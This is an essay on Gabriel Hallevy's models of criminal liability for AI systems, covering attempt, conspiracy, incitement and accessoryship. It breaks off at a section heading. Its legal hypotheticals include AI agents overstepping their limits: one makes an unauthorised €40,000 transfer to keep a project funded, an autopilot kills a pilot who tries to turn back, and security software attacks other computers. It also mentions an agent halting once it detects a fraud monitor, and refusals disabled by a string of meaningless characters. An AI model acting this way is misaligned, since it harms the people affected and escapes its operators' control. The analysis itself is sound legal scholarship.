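# Gabriel Hallevy on attempt, complicity and the "outer circles" of AI criminal liability

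## Hallevy's three basic models and the choice between tool and participant

Legal theorists debate who should answer under criminal law when an AI system does something that would be an offence if a person had done it. Programmers, manufacturers and users are the obvious candidates. Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, has argued since 2010 that the AI system itself should also be a candidate, and that courts could hold it liable under rules they already apply to people and companies. In her doctoral dissertation reviewing the field, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini treats him as the predecessor of almost all later discussion. She classes him among the "expansionists", scholars who favour punishing AI systems directly or radically changing the elements of criminal liability.

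Much of the theory depends on first deciding whether the system was a tool in someone's hands or took part in the offence in its own right. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal* (2010), Hallevy saw no real difference between robots and screwdrivers, cars or telephones as long as people used robots as mere tools. He thought the difficulty began with machines that think. Only a human can be guilty if the system was a tool, but if it was a participant, the system may be guilty as well, and the case against the humans around it changes.

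### From the 2010 articles to "outer circles"

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010) proposed three models of liability, which he has kept since, with small changes to their names. Perpetration-through-another covers a human who commits an offence by using an AI system as an instrument. Natural probable consequence liability covers a human who did not intend the offence that occurred but should have foreseen it. Direct liability covers the system itself.

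*Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (Hallevy, 2018), the authorised Turkish translation of that article, begins with a death at a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. In Hallevy's telling, a robot wrongly identified a 37-year-old worker as a threat to its task, calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into an adjacent machine, killed him with its hydraulic arm and went back to work. Industrial robots of that period repeated programmed movements, so the calculation is best read as a hypothetical. The case still poses his question clearly, because nobody at the factory had planned the death or used the robot to cause it.

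Two years after the articles, Hallevy (2012) published *The Matrix of Derivative Criminal Liability*, a book on offenders in general. It set out a theory of derivative criminal liability, meaning liability that depends on its relation to another offence. Attempted murder, for example, makes sense only by reference to murder. Hallevy classed attempt, conspiracy, probable consequence liability and the forms of complicity (participation in an offence with or through others) as derivative.

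His next book, *When Robots Kill* (2013), was for a wider public. Hallevy explains in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) that the earlier book covered only tangible robots that commit homicide and left out derivative liability. The 2015 book covers all offences and all types of advanced AI systems, whether as perpetrators, accomplices or mere instruments.

Hallevy (2019), in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, then restated the three models and their coordination in sixteen pages. He presented the paper at a conference on autonomous systems organised at the University of Lisbon, and Springer republished it in 2024. The abstract lists the three models but does not define "outer circles", and the keywords include "complicity". In the notes to the 2024 version, Hallevy cites his 2012 book beside the American cases on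 probable consequences. The "outer circles" can reasonably be read as attempt and complicity, the forms of liability beyond the lone offender who completes an offence. The boundary is not clean, however, because the 2012 book already counts perpetration-through-another and probable consequence liability as derivative, which leaves only direct liability wholly at the centre.

### The external and mental elements

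Criminal lawyers divide most offences into two parts. The external element (*actus reus*) is an act, or a failure to act where there was a duty, together with any circumstances and results the offence requires. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind. In Hallevy's scheme its highest level is knowledge, to which some offences add a specific intent. Below that come negligence and strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. A prosecution fails if any element is not proved. Hallevy observes that a spider can bite but cannot form a mental element, and that a parrot can repeat a libel without the state of mind that libel requires.

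People also take part in offences in different roles. A principal commits the offence, alone, jointly or through an instrument. An inciter causes someone else to decide to commit it. An accessory helps someone else commit it without being a principal. Hallevy would let an AI system occupy any of these roles if it met that role's legal requirements.

Hallevy's theory depends on his claim that the two elements are enough to make a human, company or AI system liable. Creativity, for instance, is irrelevant, since courts convict people who have very little of it. He therefore goes through a short list of legal definitions one at a time, asking whether a machine can satisfy each.

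Hallevy starts with the act. Giannini reports that he counts any material performance with an outward, factual presence as an act, and that he dismisses the need for a willed bodily movement as a "mongrel requirement" from the past. Many theorists include that requirement, which would exclude machines. Under Hallevy's definition, a robot that moves its hydraulic arm and strikes a bystander has performed the external element of assault. Omissions are even easier to establish, because a system with a duty to act commits one by doing nothing. For results, he uses the "but for" test of causation, in which a judge asks whether the harm would have happened without the conduct.

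Giannini notes that this view of the act is far from dominant in Western criminal law, where conduct usually has to express the will or control of an agent. It also creates a problem within Hallevy's own theory. If any material performance is an act, very simple machines can act, including an automatic door that closes on someone's hand. The external element therefore excludes almost nothing, so the theory must rely on the mental element to distinguish machines that can be offenders from those that cannot.

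For Hallevy, awareness requires that a system take in factual data through its senses, form a general picture from those data and use it. His example in the 2015 book is a robot guard that detects a movement, asks the figure to identify itself and compares the voice, image and answer with its memory. A human guard does much the same but can fall asleep. Hallevy concludes that AI systems can satisfy the awareness requirement better than people do.

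Intent is harder to establish. In the 2010 article, Hallevy equated specific intent with having a purpose, and held that a system acting towards a programmed goal has one. By 2015 he was relying on a presumption that courts use in place of direct proof, because intent concerns the future and need not be rational. In his example, a person may intend to become an elephant but cannot be aware of being one. Courts presume that offenders intended a result if they acted with awareness and foresaw the result as very highly probable. A chess program estimates how likely a move is to win and chooses accordingly. If a system similarly estimated that its conduct was very highly likely to kill someone, and went ahead, Hallevy would presume that it intended the death.

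Under this presumption, a human defendant's foresight is evidence of a will that judges already assume people have, but an AI system's foresight has to take the place of that will. Scholars who doubt that such systems can have a guilty mind will not accept this substitution. The prosecutor must also show that the system foresaw this particular result. If the system never represented the death as a possibility, it did not foresee it, however dangerous its conduct was, and the case would have to rest on negligence.

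Under Hallevy's test for negligence by a machine, a court, with the help of a computer scientist, would ask whether the system was unaware of the relevant fact, whether it had the general capability to become aware of such facts, and whether a reasonable person could have been aware of this one. He concedes that a few offences, such as hate crimes, require an emotion, and that a system without that emotion could not commit them.

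### The corporate analogy and the "odd consequence"

Hallevy answers readers who find the idea of a guilty machine strange by comparing AI entities to corporations. He wrote in 2010 that people once feared corporations and their power to commit offences, and that this fear eased considerably because corporations were subject to criminal and corporate law. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote his argument that criminal law recognised decades ago that a corporation, though not human, possesses life, freedom and a body. In the 2010 article, he found "no substantive legal difference" between the criminal liability of corporations and that of AI entities.

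The analogy with companies shows that a defendant need not be human, but it is a weaker reason for adding a new kind of defendant. According to Giannini, Ying Hu, a legal scholar who herself proposes a criminal code for robots, complains that Hallevy seems to think extending liability from companies to robots needs little justification. Companies also act through directors and employees, whose knowledge and intentions a court can examine, while direct liability would require the court to find the mental element in the machine. Giannini finds that Hallevy's 2015 book departs from his earlier publications and is at times more moderate.

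In the preface, Hallevy allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems, "at least yet". But if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are, he writes, "this odd consequence is inevitable". A legislature that dislikes the result can change the definitions, for example by making a human will part of the definition of an act, but on his account it cannot keep the present definitions and exempt machines that satisfy them.

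### Perpetration-through-another: the system as a tool

When applying the models to an incident, it makes sense to ask first whether a human set out to commit that specific offence using the system. Hallevy gives two examples. In one, a programmer writes software for a factory robot so that it will burn the factory down at night, when nobody is there. In the other, the owner of a servant robot orders it to assault anyone who enters the house, and it obeys.

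Neither human has personally committed the act that defines the offence, since the programmer set no fire and the owner struck nobody. When someone acts through a child or a person who lacks mental capacity, courts already treat the intermediary as an "innocent agent" and attribute the intermediary's conduct to the person behind it. Hallevy applies the same rule to the robot. The prosecutor must prove that the robot's conduct matched the external element of arson or assault, and that the programmer or owner had the mental element. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove anything about the robot's mind, and the robot bears no liability.

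The model suits cases in which the system is too simple to be more than an instrument, or in which it is advanced but the offender did not use its advanced capabilities. Hallevy excludes cases in which the system decided to commit the offence based on its own accumulated experience or knowledge, and cases in which nobody designed the software to commit that offence. He also excludes a system that works as a "semi-innocent" agent.

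The same product could therefore be a tool in one incident and a participant in the next, so the line between the two matters. Hallevy gives a little guidance in a note to the 2024 version of the paper, where he describes a system "used as an instrument and not as a participant" even though it processes information while being used. Processing information, then, cannot be the dividing line. Judging by his examples, a better test is where the decision to commit the offence came from. The arson robot may have needed to find its way through the building, but the programmer had already decided to burn it down.

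Hallevy names only two people who might be liable for what the tool does, the programmer and the user. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022), in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, add the producer when they restate the model. They conclude that his models are novel but do not sufficiently answer the existing questions about culpability. D. J. J. Kim (2017), in a thesis that Giannini cites, similarly objects that the models leave out hardware manufacturers and that tracing each line of code to an individual programmer would be a monumental task.

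### Natural probable consequence liability: the offence nobody planned

Hallevy also considers offences that no human intended. In one example, an autopilot's task includes protecting the mission. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the system treats this as a threat to the mission and removes it, perhaps by cutting off the pilot's air supply or firing the ejection seat, and the pilot dies. In another example, security software determines that the best way to protect a computer is to enter dangerous websites and destroy the software it finds there, which is a computer offence.

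Perpetration-through-another fails here because the programmer had no intent to kill or to attack other computers. The prosecutor would have to prove that the offence was a natural and probable consequence of what the programmer or user did, and that a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the programmer or user actually knew the offence would occur. The extent of liability depends on the programmer's own fault, and Giannini distinguishes three situations.

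A programmer who had no criminal intent and took proper care is not liable for anything, even if the system killed someone.

A programmer who was careless but had no criminal intent is liable for an offence of negligence, if the legal system has one for that kind of harm. In the autopilot case, the most serious charge would be negligent homicide. Hallevy discussed such cases under the natural probable consequence model in 2010. Giannini instead puts them under the ordinary rules on negligence, but the programmer faces the same charge under both classifications.

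The third programmer planned an offence, and the system went further than the plan. In Hallevy's example, a system programmed to rob a bank but not to kill anyone kills a person who resists during the robbery. Hallevy considers negligence too mild a response to the danger the programmer created. He would convict the programmer of both the robbery and the killing, treating the killing as an offence requiring knowledge and intent. The model is really meant for this situation, and this is by far the harshest result it produces, since the programmer never intended a death.

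The medical example from the 2015 book shows how liability depends on these distinctions. A diagnostic system that learns from past cases misdiagnoses a patient, who is given the wrong treatment and dies. In Hallevy's example, an analysis finds that the system was negligent and met both elements of negligent homicide. He then considers the programmer, whose liability has to rest on the original programming rather than on anyone's later decision to follow the diagnosis. If the programmer had built the system to kill patients, the programmer would be liable for murder through perpetration-through-another. The programmer did not do so, and Hallevy therefore suggests that probable consequence liability "may be relevant".

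The doctrine fits this case awkwardly because the programmer had planned no offence. A careful programmer should be acquitted, and one who skipped obvious tests should face negligent homicide at most. The doctrine would apply fully if the programmer had designed the system to recommend needless treatments to defraud insurers, and a patient had died from one. The fraud would then be the planned offence, and the death the further offence that the programmer should have foreseen.

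The main criticism of the model concerns this extension of the doctrine from accomplices to programmers. Courts developed the doctrine for people who join a criminal plan, one of whom then commits a further offence. Hallevy justifies its severity by the danger of associations formed to commit crimes. A programmer writing diagnostic software has joined no such association, so this justification does not apply. The bank robbery example does involve a criminal plan, but the only other party is a machine, and the argument from association works only if one already accepts that a machine can be an associate.

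Foreseeability is a further problem. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, writing about self-driving cars, note that neither programmers nor users can foresee everything a learning robot may do. They can be certain only that it "will devise its own solutions". If courts require foresight of the specific harm, many programmers will escape liability. If courts require only a general awareness that the system is unpredictable, almost any harm becomes foreseeable, and careful programmers lose the protection the model is supposed to give them. Bo, writing about the programmers of autonomous vehicles and weapons, asks instead whether the programmer had control over the technology, which at least draws attention to something the programmer could have done differently.

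### Direct liability, alone and in combination

Direct liability does not depend on any particular programmer or user. The prosecutor must prove that the system itself performed the external element and had the mental element, by the tests of awareness, presumed intent or negligence already described. Hallevy then extends the usual defences to machines, with some adjustment. A police AI system that makes an unlawful arrest on orders would have the same defence as a human officer, unless the order was manifestly unlawful. He compares a computer virus to intoxication and suggests that a malfunction might support a plea of insanity. If it did, the court could again consider the humans' liability, since an insane person is a standard example of an innocent agent.

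Hallevy insists that an AI system's criminal liability adds to that of the programmer or user without reducing it. In the bank robbery, the programmer is liable for the killing under the natural probable consequence model, and the robot is also directly liable unless it was an innocent agent. In the medical case, the system would be liable for negligent homicide, and a careless programmer could be liable for the same death.

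The programmer may also be a machine. Giannini imagines system X programming system Y to gain illegal access to a computer. Y does so, then intentionally uses the access to steal the victim's identity and commit online frauds. Y is directly liable for the frauds, and X is liable for them as a natural probable consequence of the offence it planned. Hallevy adds that when the planner is an AI system, direct liability must apply alongside the other model, because X can be liable only if it can satisfy both elements itself.

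An AI system cannot be both an innocent instrument and a guilty offender in the same offence. So if a human planned a burglary and the system took part with the awareness that burglary requires, perpetration-through-another no longer applies to the human, who must instead be a joint perpetrator, an inciter or an accessory, depending on who decided to commit the burglary and who carried it out.

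## Derivative liability and attempt

Hallevy wrote his 2012 book on derivative criminal liability because he thought nobody had yet offered a single general theory of attempt and complicity. His later work on AI systems relies on the book.

### Personal liability and the object-offence

Hallevy starts from the principle of personal liability, which he ranks as the fourth fundamental principle of criminal law, alongside legality, conduct and culpability. It concerns who took part in an offence and how far the offence got, from planning to completion. In its simplest form, it means that people are liable only for their own wrongs. Hallevy contrasts this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder's son was put to death if a house the builder had built collapsed and killed the owner's son. He traces the principle to the rule in Deuteronomy that fathers shall not die for their children's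 sins, nor children for their fathers', which he considers its first statement.

If applied strictly, the principle lets too many people go free. In a case Hallevy takes from the Babylonian Talmud, ten people together beat a victim to death. If the prosecution cannot prove which of them caused the death, all ten go free. A person who hired the ten but struck nobody would also go free, as would a gunman who fired at the victim and missed. Derivative liability allows courts to convict these people without returning to collective punishment. Each is liable for their own act, but a court judges that act by its relation to the killing.

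The killing here is the object-offence, and Hallevy calls its relation to the derivative liability "derivation-assimilation". In his example, courts can convict a bachelor of bigamy if he helped another man marry a second wife. The bachelor's liability derives from the other man's offence, and he is guilty of an offence that he could not have committed alone.

An object-offence can itself be derivative. In Hallevy's example, A wants D dead but lacks the skill to kill. A knows of a professional assassin, C, but expects C to suspect a police trap if A asks directly. A asks B, a friend of both, to ask C, and C kills D. B incited C, so B's liability derives from the murder. A incited B to incite C, so A's liability derives from B's incitement and only indirectly from the murder. Hallevy points out that no legal system explicitly defines an offence of inciting someone to incite. A prosecutor does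 not need one if one derivative offence can be based on another, because incitement to murder can then serve as the object-offence.

If B were an AI assistant, the number of derivations would depend on whether the assistant was a tool. An assistant that merely passed on a message would not be an inciter, just as a telephone would not be, and A would have incited C directly. There would be two derivations only if the assistant itself met the elements of incitement.

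### The three ranges of the matrix

Hallevy places the forms of derivative liability in a space with three dimensions, which he calls ranges. Their names suggest what each one measures.

The early planning range concerns how much planning came before the offence. Partners who prepare a burglary for weeks would be near one end, and a passer-by who holds a door open for a burglar on impulse would be near the other.

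The range of factual element specificity concerns how closely a person's conduct must match the external element of the object-offence. A burglar who fails has usually done part of what the definition of burglary describes, but an inciter can use any words that persuade, and an accessory can lend a ladder. Hallevy notes that in German law the elements of incitement and accessoryship are independent of the elements of the offence.

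The range of mental element adjustment concerns how far the required state of mind departs from the one in the object-offence. For example, recklessness is enough for some forms of manslaughter, but attempt generally requires a purpose to complete the offence. A prosecutor who charges an attempt may therefore have to prove more about the defendant's mind, and less about what happened, than for the completed offence.

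Hallevy also pairs the ranges with one another, and the pairing of the factual and mental ranges matters most for attempt. The less a person has done, the more a conviction depends on what the person meant to do. According to Hallevy, Roman lawyers took this to an extreme by treating the intent as the deed and requiring only a minimal act. He adds that many confused the mental element of an offence with the attempt to commit it. As a result, they had difficulty building a coherent doctrine.

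A lawyer can use the matrix to identify which elements a charge requires, but not to determine whether a given defendant is capable of satisfying them. When the defendant is an AI system, this limitation is most serious for the mental elements.

### From preparation to attempt

A planned offence usually begins with an idea and a decision, moves through preparation to execution, and ends in completion. Courts do not punish the idea or the decision alone. Legislatures make some kinds of preparation, such as conspiracy, an offence, but otherwise a person who has only prepared is not yet liable. Attempt covers the stage between preparation and completion.

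Legal systems differ on when an attempt begins. Under section 22 of the German Penal Code, which Hallevy quotes, it begins when people immediately set about carrying out the offence as they picture it. English courts look for an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. A burglar who buys a crowbar is still preparing, and one who forces a window with it has begun an attempt under all three tests. The tests can give different results for a burglar who waits outside for the owner to leave. In *Criminal Attempts*, Yaffe (2014) lists the line between attempt and solicitation (asking someone else to commit the offence) among the problems that have baffled courts and commentators.

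Part of the external element must also be missing, since otherwise the offence is complete. If a neighbour interrupts the burglar at the window, some of the conduct is missing. If a gunman misses, the result is missing. If a man asks for sexual photographs from someone he takes for a child, but the other person is an undercover police officer, a circumstance is missing. In each case the prosecutor makes up for the missing part by relying on what the defendant was trying to do.

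For this reason courts usually require a purpose to complete the offence. In *The Mental Element Requirement*, a chapter of the 2012 book, Hallevy cites the English case of *Mohan* (1975), in which a driver drove at a police officer, who jumped clear. The trial judge had told the jury that recklessness was enough, so the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction for attempt. It held that the accused must have decided to bring about the offence as far as they could, whether or not they desired the result. This definition helps Hallevy's argument because a system without desires might still make decisions.

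The purpose may not have to cover every element. In *Khan* (1990), which Hallevy also cites, the Court of Appeal held that a man could be guilty of attempted rape if he intended intercourse and was reckless about whether the woman consented. The same court took a stricter view in *Pace* (2014), so English law is unsettled on this point. The question matters for AI agents because many of the offences they might attempt depend on a similar circumstance, such as the lack of permission to use an account.

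### Impossible attempts and withdrawal

Hallevy considers whether his matrix might wrongly exclude impossible attempts and wrongly include attempts from which the person withdraws. He says a court can convict a person of attempted murder for using a voodoo puppet against someone. This makes sense if an attempt depends on how the attempter pictures the act. A person who sticks a pin in the puppet, convinced that this will kill, has decided to kill and has done everything that seemed necessary to do it.

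Courts have convicted people on similar reasoning when the mistake was an ordinary one. In *State v. Mitchell*, a Missouri case of 1902, a man shot into a house to kill someone he wrongly believed was there, and was convicted of attempted murder. The puppet is a weaker case because a person who relies on curses is harmless for as long as they do so, whereas the man with the gun may succeed next time. Section 23 of the German criminal code allows a court to reduce or waive punishment when someone failed to see, out of gross ignorance, that the attempt could never succeed. Most German scholars regard purely magical attempts as no offence, so Hallevy's answer would not hold everywhere.

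His view has an awkward consequence for AI systems, which developers often test in simulated environments. Suppose a system in such a test tries to empty a fictitious bank account that it represents as real. On Hallevy's premises, it would have committed an attempt, like the man who shot into the house. If it instead represented the account as part of a test, it would have had no purpose to take anyone's money.

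Someone who has begun an attempt can still escape liability for it by withdrawing. Under section 24 of the German code, they must voluntarily give up the attempt or prevent its completion. If the offence fails for another reason, a voluntary and serious effort to prevent it is enough. When several people take part, one who merely walks away generally remains liable.

Hallevy describes this defence as abandonment out of sincere regret, but the section he quotes requires only that the person acted voluntarily. The difference could decide the case of an AI agent that dropped an unlawful plan because it had found a lawful way to reach the same goal. Its decision could well count as voluntary, but few people would call it regret. Since Hallevy accepts that a system without the relevant emotion cannot commit a hate crime, he would have difficulty granting such a system a defence that depends on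 remorse. An agent that stopped because it had detected a fraud monitor would probably fail either test. Under the Model Penal Code, giving up because detection has become more likely is not voluntary.

### A stopped bank transfer

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent with access to a company's payment system orders a transfer of €40,000 to an outside account, without authority, after estimating a 95% chance that the payment will go through. The bank blocks it and no money moves. For simplicity, the object-offence here is causing a loss by a knowingly unauthorised transfer. The agent has performed the conduct and the circumstance is present, but the result is missing. Collecting the account details would have been preparation, but placing the order goes well beyond that, so the requirement still to be established is purpose.

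Suppose first that an employee told the agent to send the money to the employee's own account. If the agent was a tool, the employee is guilty of an attempt through perpetration-through-another. The employee's purpose is enough, whatever the agent's estimate. It is less clear when the attempt began. The Model Penal Code lists asking an innocent agent to carry out part of an offence among the acts that can be a substantial step, so an American court might find an attempt as soon as the employee gave the instruction. If the agent was a participant, the same instruction would be incitement. Whether the agent was a tool or a participant therefore affects both which offence the employee committed and when.

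Suppose instead that the agent chose the transfer. Its operator had asked it only to keep a project running, and it planned to pay for the project from an account that it represented as off limits. This is a case for direct liability. The agent's plan depended on the money arriving, which is good evidence of purpose. The evidence would be equally good if the agent had put its chances at 5%, just as a sniper who takes a very difficult shot is still attempting murder. The operator had no purpose to cause a loss and had planned no other offence. Carelessness cannot make the operator guilty of an attempt, so only the agent could face that charge.

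If the agent instead made the transfer by mistake, because it misread an invoice and classed the payment as approved, there was no attempt. It still estimated a 95% chance of success, as it might for any routine payment, but it was not aware that it lacked authority, so it was negligent at most. If it had registered a serious doubt about the approval and gone ahead anyway, a prosecutor could try to rely on *Khan*, but the object-offence here requires knowledge, and a court that followed *Pace* would acquit.

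None of these cases can be decided from the 95% figure, which is the same in all of them, because it measures how likely the transfer is to succeed and purpose depends on what the agent was trying to achieve. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, similarly separate the role of intent in allocating blame from its role in questions of foreseeable risk.

Foresight matters more when the loss is a side effect. Suppose the agent was closing an unused account to save fees. It foresaw a 95% chance that this would send the balance to a former supplier under an old instruction, and it knew it had no authority to pay the supplier. Hallevy would then apply his presumption that an offender who foresees a result as very highly probable intends it.

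The authorities he cites give that presumption uneven support. In *Walker and Hayles* (1990), an attempted murder case in which two men dropped a victim from a third-floor balcony, the Court of Appeal accepted a jury direction that referred to a very high degree of probability. In *Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords required virtual certainty. In the notes to the 2024 version of his paper, Hallevy quotes the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge, which requires a person to be aware that a result is "practically certain". A result that fails to occur one time in twenty might satisfy the test in *Walker and Hayles*, but it is hard to call practically certain.

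Even certainty would not settle the matter in every legal system. Under the Model Penal Code, a belief that one's conduct will cause the result can replace purpose in an attempt. In *Mohan*, by contrast, the court treated foresight of likely consequences as evidence of intent but refused to equate the two. Section 8 of the English Criminal Justice Act 1967, which Hallevy quotes in *The Mental Element Requirement*, likewise leaves a jury free to decide on all the evidence. The philosopher Bebhinn Donnelly-Lazarov takes a stricter view, holding that a person's reason for acting makes the act an attempt, as Levy (2016) explains in a review of her book on attempts. The agent closed the account to save fees, so on her view it did not attempt to pay the supplier, however likely the payment was.

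Foresight of a probable result is therefore not enough by itself to establish purpose, and a prosecutor would do better to look at what the agent did next. If it split the €40,000 into smaller payments and tried again after the block, it was probably aiming to move the money. If it closed the account and left the balance there, paying the supplier was probably never its aim.

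## Joint perpetration, conspiracy, incitement and accessoryship between humans and AI systems

Once an AI system counts as a participant rather than a tool, a court has to decide what role it played and what role that leaves for the human. Hallevy classifies the roles along two axes, which he calls directness and primariness. A perpetrator is direct and primary. An inciter is primary but indirect, because someone else commits the offence that the inciter set in motion. An accessory is indirect and secondary, and contributes to an offence that others commit.

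The classification affects sentencing. Hallevy treats joint perpetration and perpetration-through-another in German law as direct complicity, and incitement and accessoryship as indirect. German courts can punish an inciter as severely as a perpetrator but must give an accessory a lower sentence. Someone who talked an AI agent into a fraud would therefore face the same range of punishment as someone who committed it personally, while someone who only lent the agent a bank account would face a lower range. According to Hallevy, the Talmud distinguished the two more sharply, exempting accessories but holding inciters liable.

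It is hard to think of a participant who is direct but secondary. In *Criminal Case (Tel Aviv) 40013/05 State of Israel v. Uri Resch* (2011), the court quotes Israel's Supreme Court as explaining that an accessory is someone outside the group of main perpetrators, not a joint perpetrator with an auxiliary part. A lookout who belongs to the gang can therefore be a joint perpetrator despite having a small job.

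### Joint perpetration and the shared plan

People who commit an offence together rarely all do the same thing. Hallevy addresses this with the idea of "collective conduct", under which a court adds up what the joint perpetrators did and asks whether the total satisfies the external element. Section 29 of Israel's Penal Law treats joint perpetrators' acts similarly. It does not matter if "some of them were committed by one and some by another", according to the section as quoted in the murder judgment *Serious Crimes Case (Center) 16924-10-22 State of Israel v. Iman Musrati* (2026).

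Only conduct is collective, so each partner presumably still needs the mental element of the offence. If one partner made a false statement in good faith and another knew it was false, a court could not treat them as joint perpetrators of fraud, and the first would instead be the second's innocent instrument.

Adding up people's conduct is fair only if something connects them. For Hallevy, the connection begins with conspiracy, an agreement to commit the offence, which he treats as the preparatory stage of joint perpetration. His author biography on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's website credits him with "the conspiracy test in the law of complicity" and says that Israel's Supreme Court has embraced it. The name suggests that people who joined the plan before the offence are joint perpetrators, and people who helped without joining it are accessories. Under that rule, a planner who stayed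 at home would be a joint perpetrator, and a stranger who helped carry the stolen goods would be an accessory.

The Israeli law described in *Musrati* is more complicated. Courts ask whether someone's acts committed the offence or only enabled it, how much control the person had over events, and whether the person was in the "inner circle" of the offence or in a more external one, like an accessory. (Hallevy may have had this image in mind when he chose the phrase "outer circles", although joint perpetrators are in the inner circle here.) Judges then combine these tests. The stronger a person's mental element, the less that person needs to have done, and the judgment mentions a proposal to treat involvement in planning the same way. Shared planning is therefore very important, but it is only part of the test. The trade-off resembles the one in Hallevy's matrix, which pairs early planning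 with the external element.

The defendant in *Musrati* drove past the victim's house at least six times in about 25 minutes on the morning of the murder, waiting for him to leave. The court found that his part in tracking the victim that day was enough to place him deep in the inner circle. An AI agent with access to the victim's phone could have supplied the same information about the victim's movements. Whether it was a joint perpetrator, an accessory or a tool would depend on what it knew about the murder and whether it had joined the plan, because the tracking would look the same in every case.

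It is less clear what joining a plan means for an AI system. Human conspirators seldom write their agreements down, so courts usually infer them from behaviour. An AI agent may leave a complete log, but a message in which it agrees to help is weak evidence, because such systems agree to most requests. Better evidence would be that the agent proposed a division of the work, changed its own part to fit the human's and warned of a problem the human had missed. A sceptic could still argue that the agent was only carrying out an instruction well.

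Under the Model Penal Code, this question arises even if a prosecutor wants to convict only the human. Someone can be guilty of conspiracy when the other party is "irresponsible" or immune from prosecution, but the other party must still be a person. The Code counts a corporation as a person where relevant and does not mention machines.

### Five ways to divide an offence

Hallevy distinguishes five ways joint perpetrators can divide the components of the external element. These can be illustrated by three people who together plan and commit an offence that consists of forging a document, presenting it to a bank and collecting the money.

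- With no overlap, one partner forges the document, another presents it and the third collects the money.
- With partial overlap, two partners forge the document together, and one of them then goes to the bank with the third.
- One partner may fulfil every component, while the others fulfil some of them or none.
- Several partners, but not all, may fulfil every component. Two of the three might each forge, present and collect on a document of their own.
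- All three may do so.

Under the conspiracy test, all three are joint perpetrators in each of these divisions, even when one partner does everything and the other two may have done nothing that the definition of the offence describes. This division is likely to be common between humans and AI agents, because an agent that can forge the document, submit it and move the money without help leaves its human partner with nothing to do after the planning.

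*Two Cases in Complicity* instead treats a person who fulfils any element of an offence as a perpetrator, not a helper. It criticises two American decisions in which courts treated both people who shot a victim as murderers, even though in one case nobody knew whose shots had been fatal. It proposes looking more closely at who fulfilled which element, and reviving an English doctrine called "joint principality" for some cases. A test based on elements would be easier to apply to an AI agent, because investigators can often establish what the agent did more easily than what it had agreed to. However, it would give a court less reason to treat the human who only planned the forgery as a perpetrator.

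### Incitement

Legal systems differ on what an inciter must do. Section 26 of the German code, which Hallevy quotes in *The Mental Element Requirement*, applies to anyone who intentionally induces another to commit an intentional unlawful act. The French code lists the means of incitement, including gifts, promises, threats and orders. Under the Model Penal Code, which calls the offence solicitation, a request is enough if its purpose is to promote or facilitate the crime. Hallevy regards this "purposefulness" as a general characteristic of derivative liability.

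Incitement differs from perpetration-through-another and accessoryship in who decided to commit the offence, and when. In Hallevy's account of Roman law, an offence was perpetration-through-another if the two people were in a hierarchy and the one who carried it out had not decided to commit it. If that person had made the decision, the other could be an inciter. Nobody can incite a person who has already decided, so someone who only encourages such a person is an accessory.

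People nearly always rank above AI agents, since people give the orders and developers train agents to follow them. The decision is therefore the only useful part of the Roman test. To show incitement, a prosecutor would need evidence that the agent could have refused and that the human's words changed what it did. If the agent declined twice and then agreed after a long argument, that would be some evidence. But a human who disabled the agent's refusals with a string of meaningless characters bypassed a safeguard rather than persuading the agent, because the characters gave it no reason to commit the offence.

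The agent would also have to know what it was being persuaded to do. In *Curr* (1968), an English case that Hallevy cites, a man sent women to collect family allowances that were not payable to them. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for soliciting the offence because the prosecution had not proved that the women had the guilty knowledge the offence required. English law has since changed, but the case illustrates the difference between inciting an offender and using an innocent agent.

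An AI system might also be the inciter. Hallevy opens his 2012 book with an inciter that is not human, the serpent in Genesis, which God punishes for persuading the woman to eat the fruit. Hallevy points out that nobody had forbidden the serpent to eat it. By the same reasoning, an AI system that persuaded a man to commit bigamy could be an inciter even though it cannot marry. Companies, which are not human either, can already be guilty of incitement. In *Invicta Plastics v Clare* (1976), which Hallevy also cites, an English court upheld a company's conviction for inciting magazine readers to use an unlicensed device that detected police radar. However, people at the company were responsible for the advertisement, and a court could look to their intentions. If an AI system wrote an advertisement without instructions, the court would have to find the purpose in the system.

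### Accessoryship

The external element of accessoryship is very wide. Section 31 of the Israeli law covers acts meant to enable the offence, make it easier, secure it or prevent the perpetrator's capture, and any other contribution to the conditions for it. Hallevy says a court can convict a maid as an accomplice to burglary for leaving an open window as it was. This makes most sense if closing the window was her job and she left it open for the burglars. An AI agent that a company uses to remove fraudulent advertisements could similarly help a fraudster by recognising an advertisement as false and leaving it online.

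Almost any help can make someone an accessory, so the mental element has to exclude innocent helpers. In *Hicks v. United States* (1893), one man shot another after Hicks, who was nearby, told the victim to take off his hat and die like a man. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Hicks must have intended his words to encourage the killer. In *State v. Gladstone* (1970), a man with too little marijuana to sell drew a buyer a map to someone else's house. The Washington Supreme Court reversed his conviction for aiding the sale because no evidence showed that he meant to help the seller. Hallevy cites both cases. A chatbot whose answer happened to encourage a killer or lead a buyer to a dealer would have a similar defence.

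Legal systems disagree about whether knowledge is enough to make someone an accessory. The French code punishes anyone who knowingly facilitates an offence, while many American courts also require a purpose to help it succeed. Hallevy's preface describes a case that is hard to judge on this distinction. In 2001 Bernd Brandes asked a friend for a lift to the town where another man had agreed to kill and eat him. The friend knew why Brandes was going and agreed to drive him. Hallevy asks whether the friend was an accessory to murder. A general-purpose AI assistant would often be in a similar position if it recognised that a user was planning an offence and helped anyway because it helps with most things. It would know about the offence, but it would be difficult to find in its behaviour any purpose to help the offence succeed.

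### One online fraud in five versions

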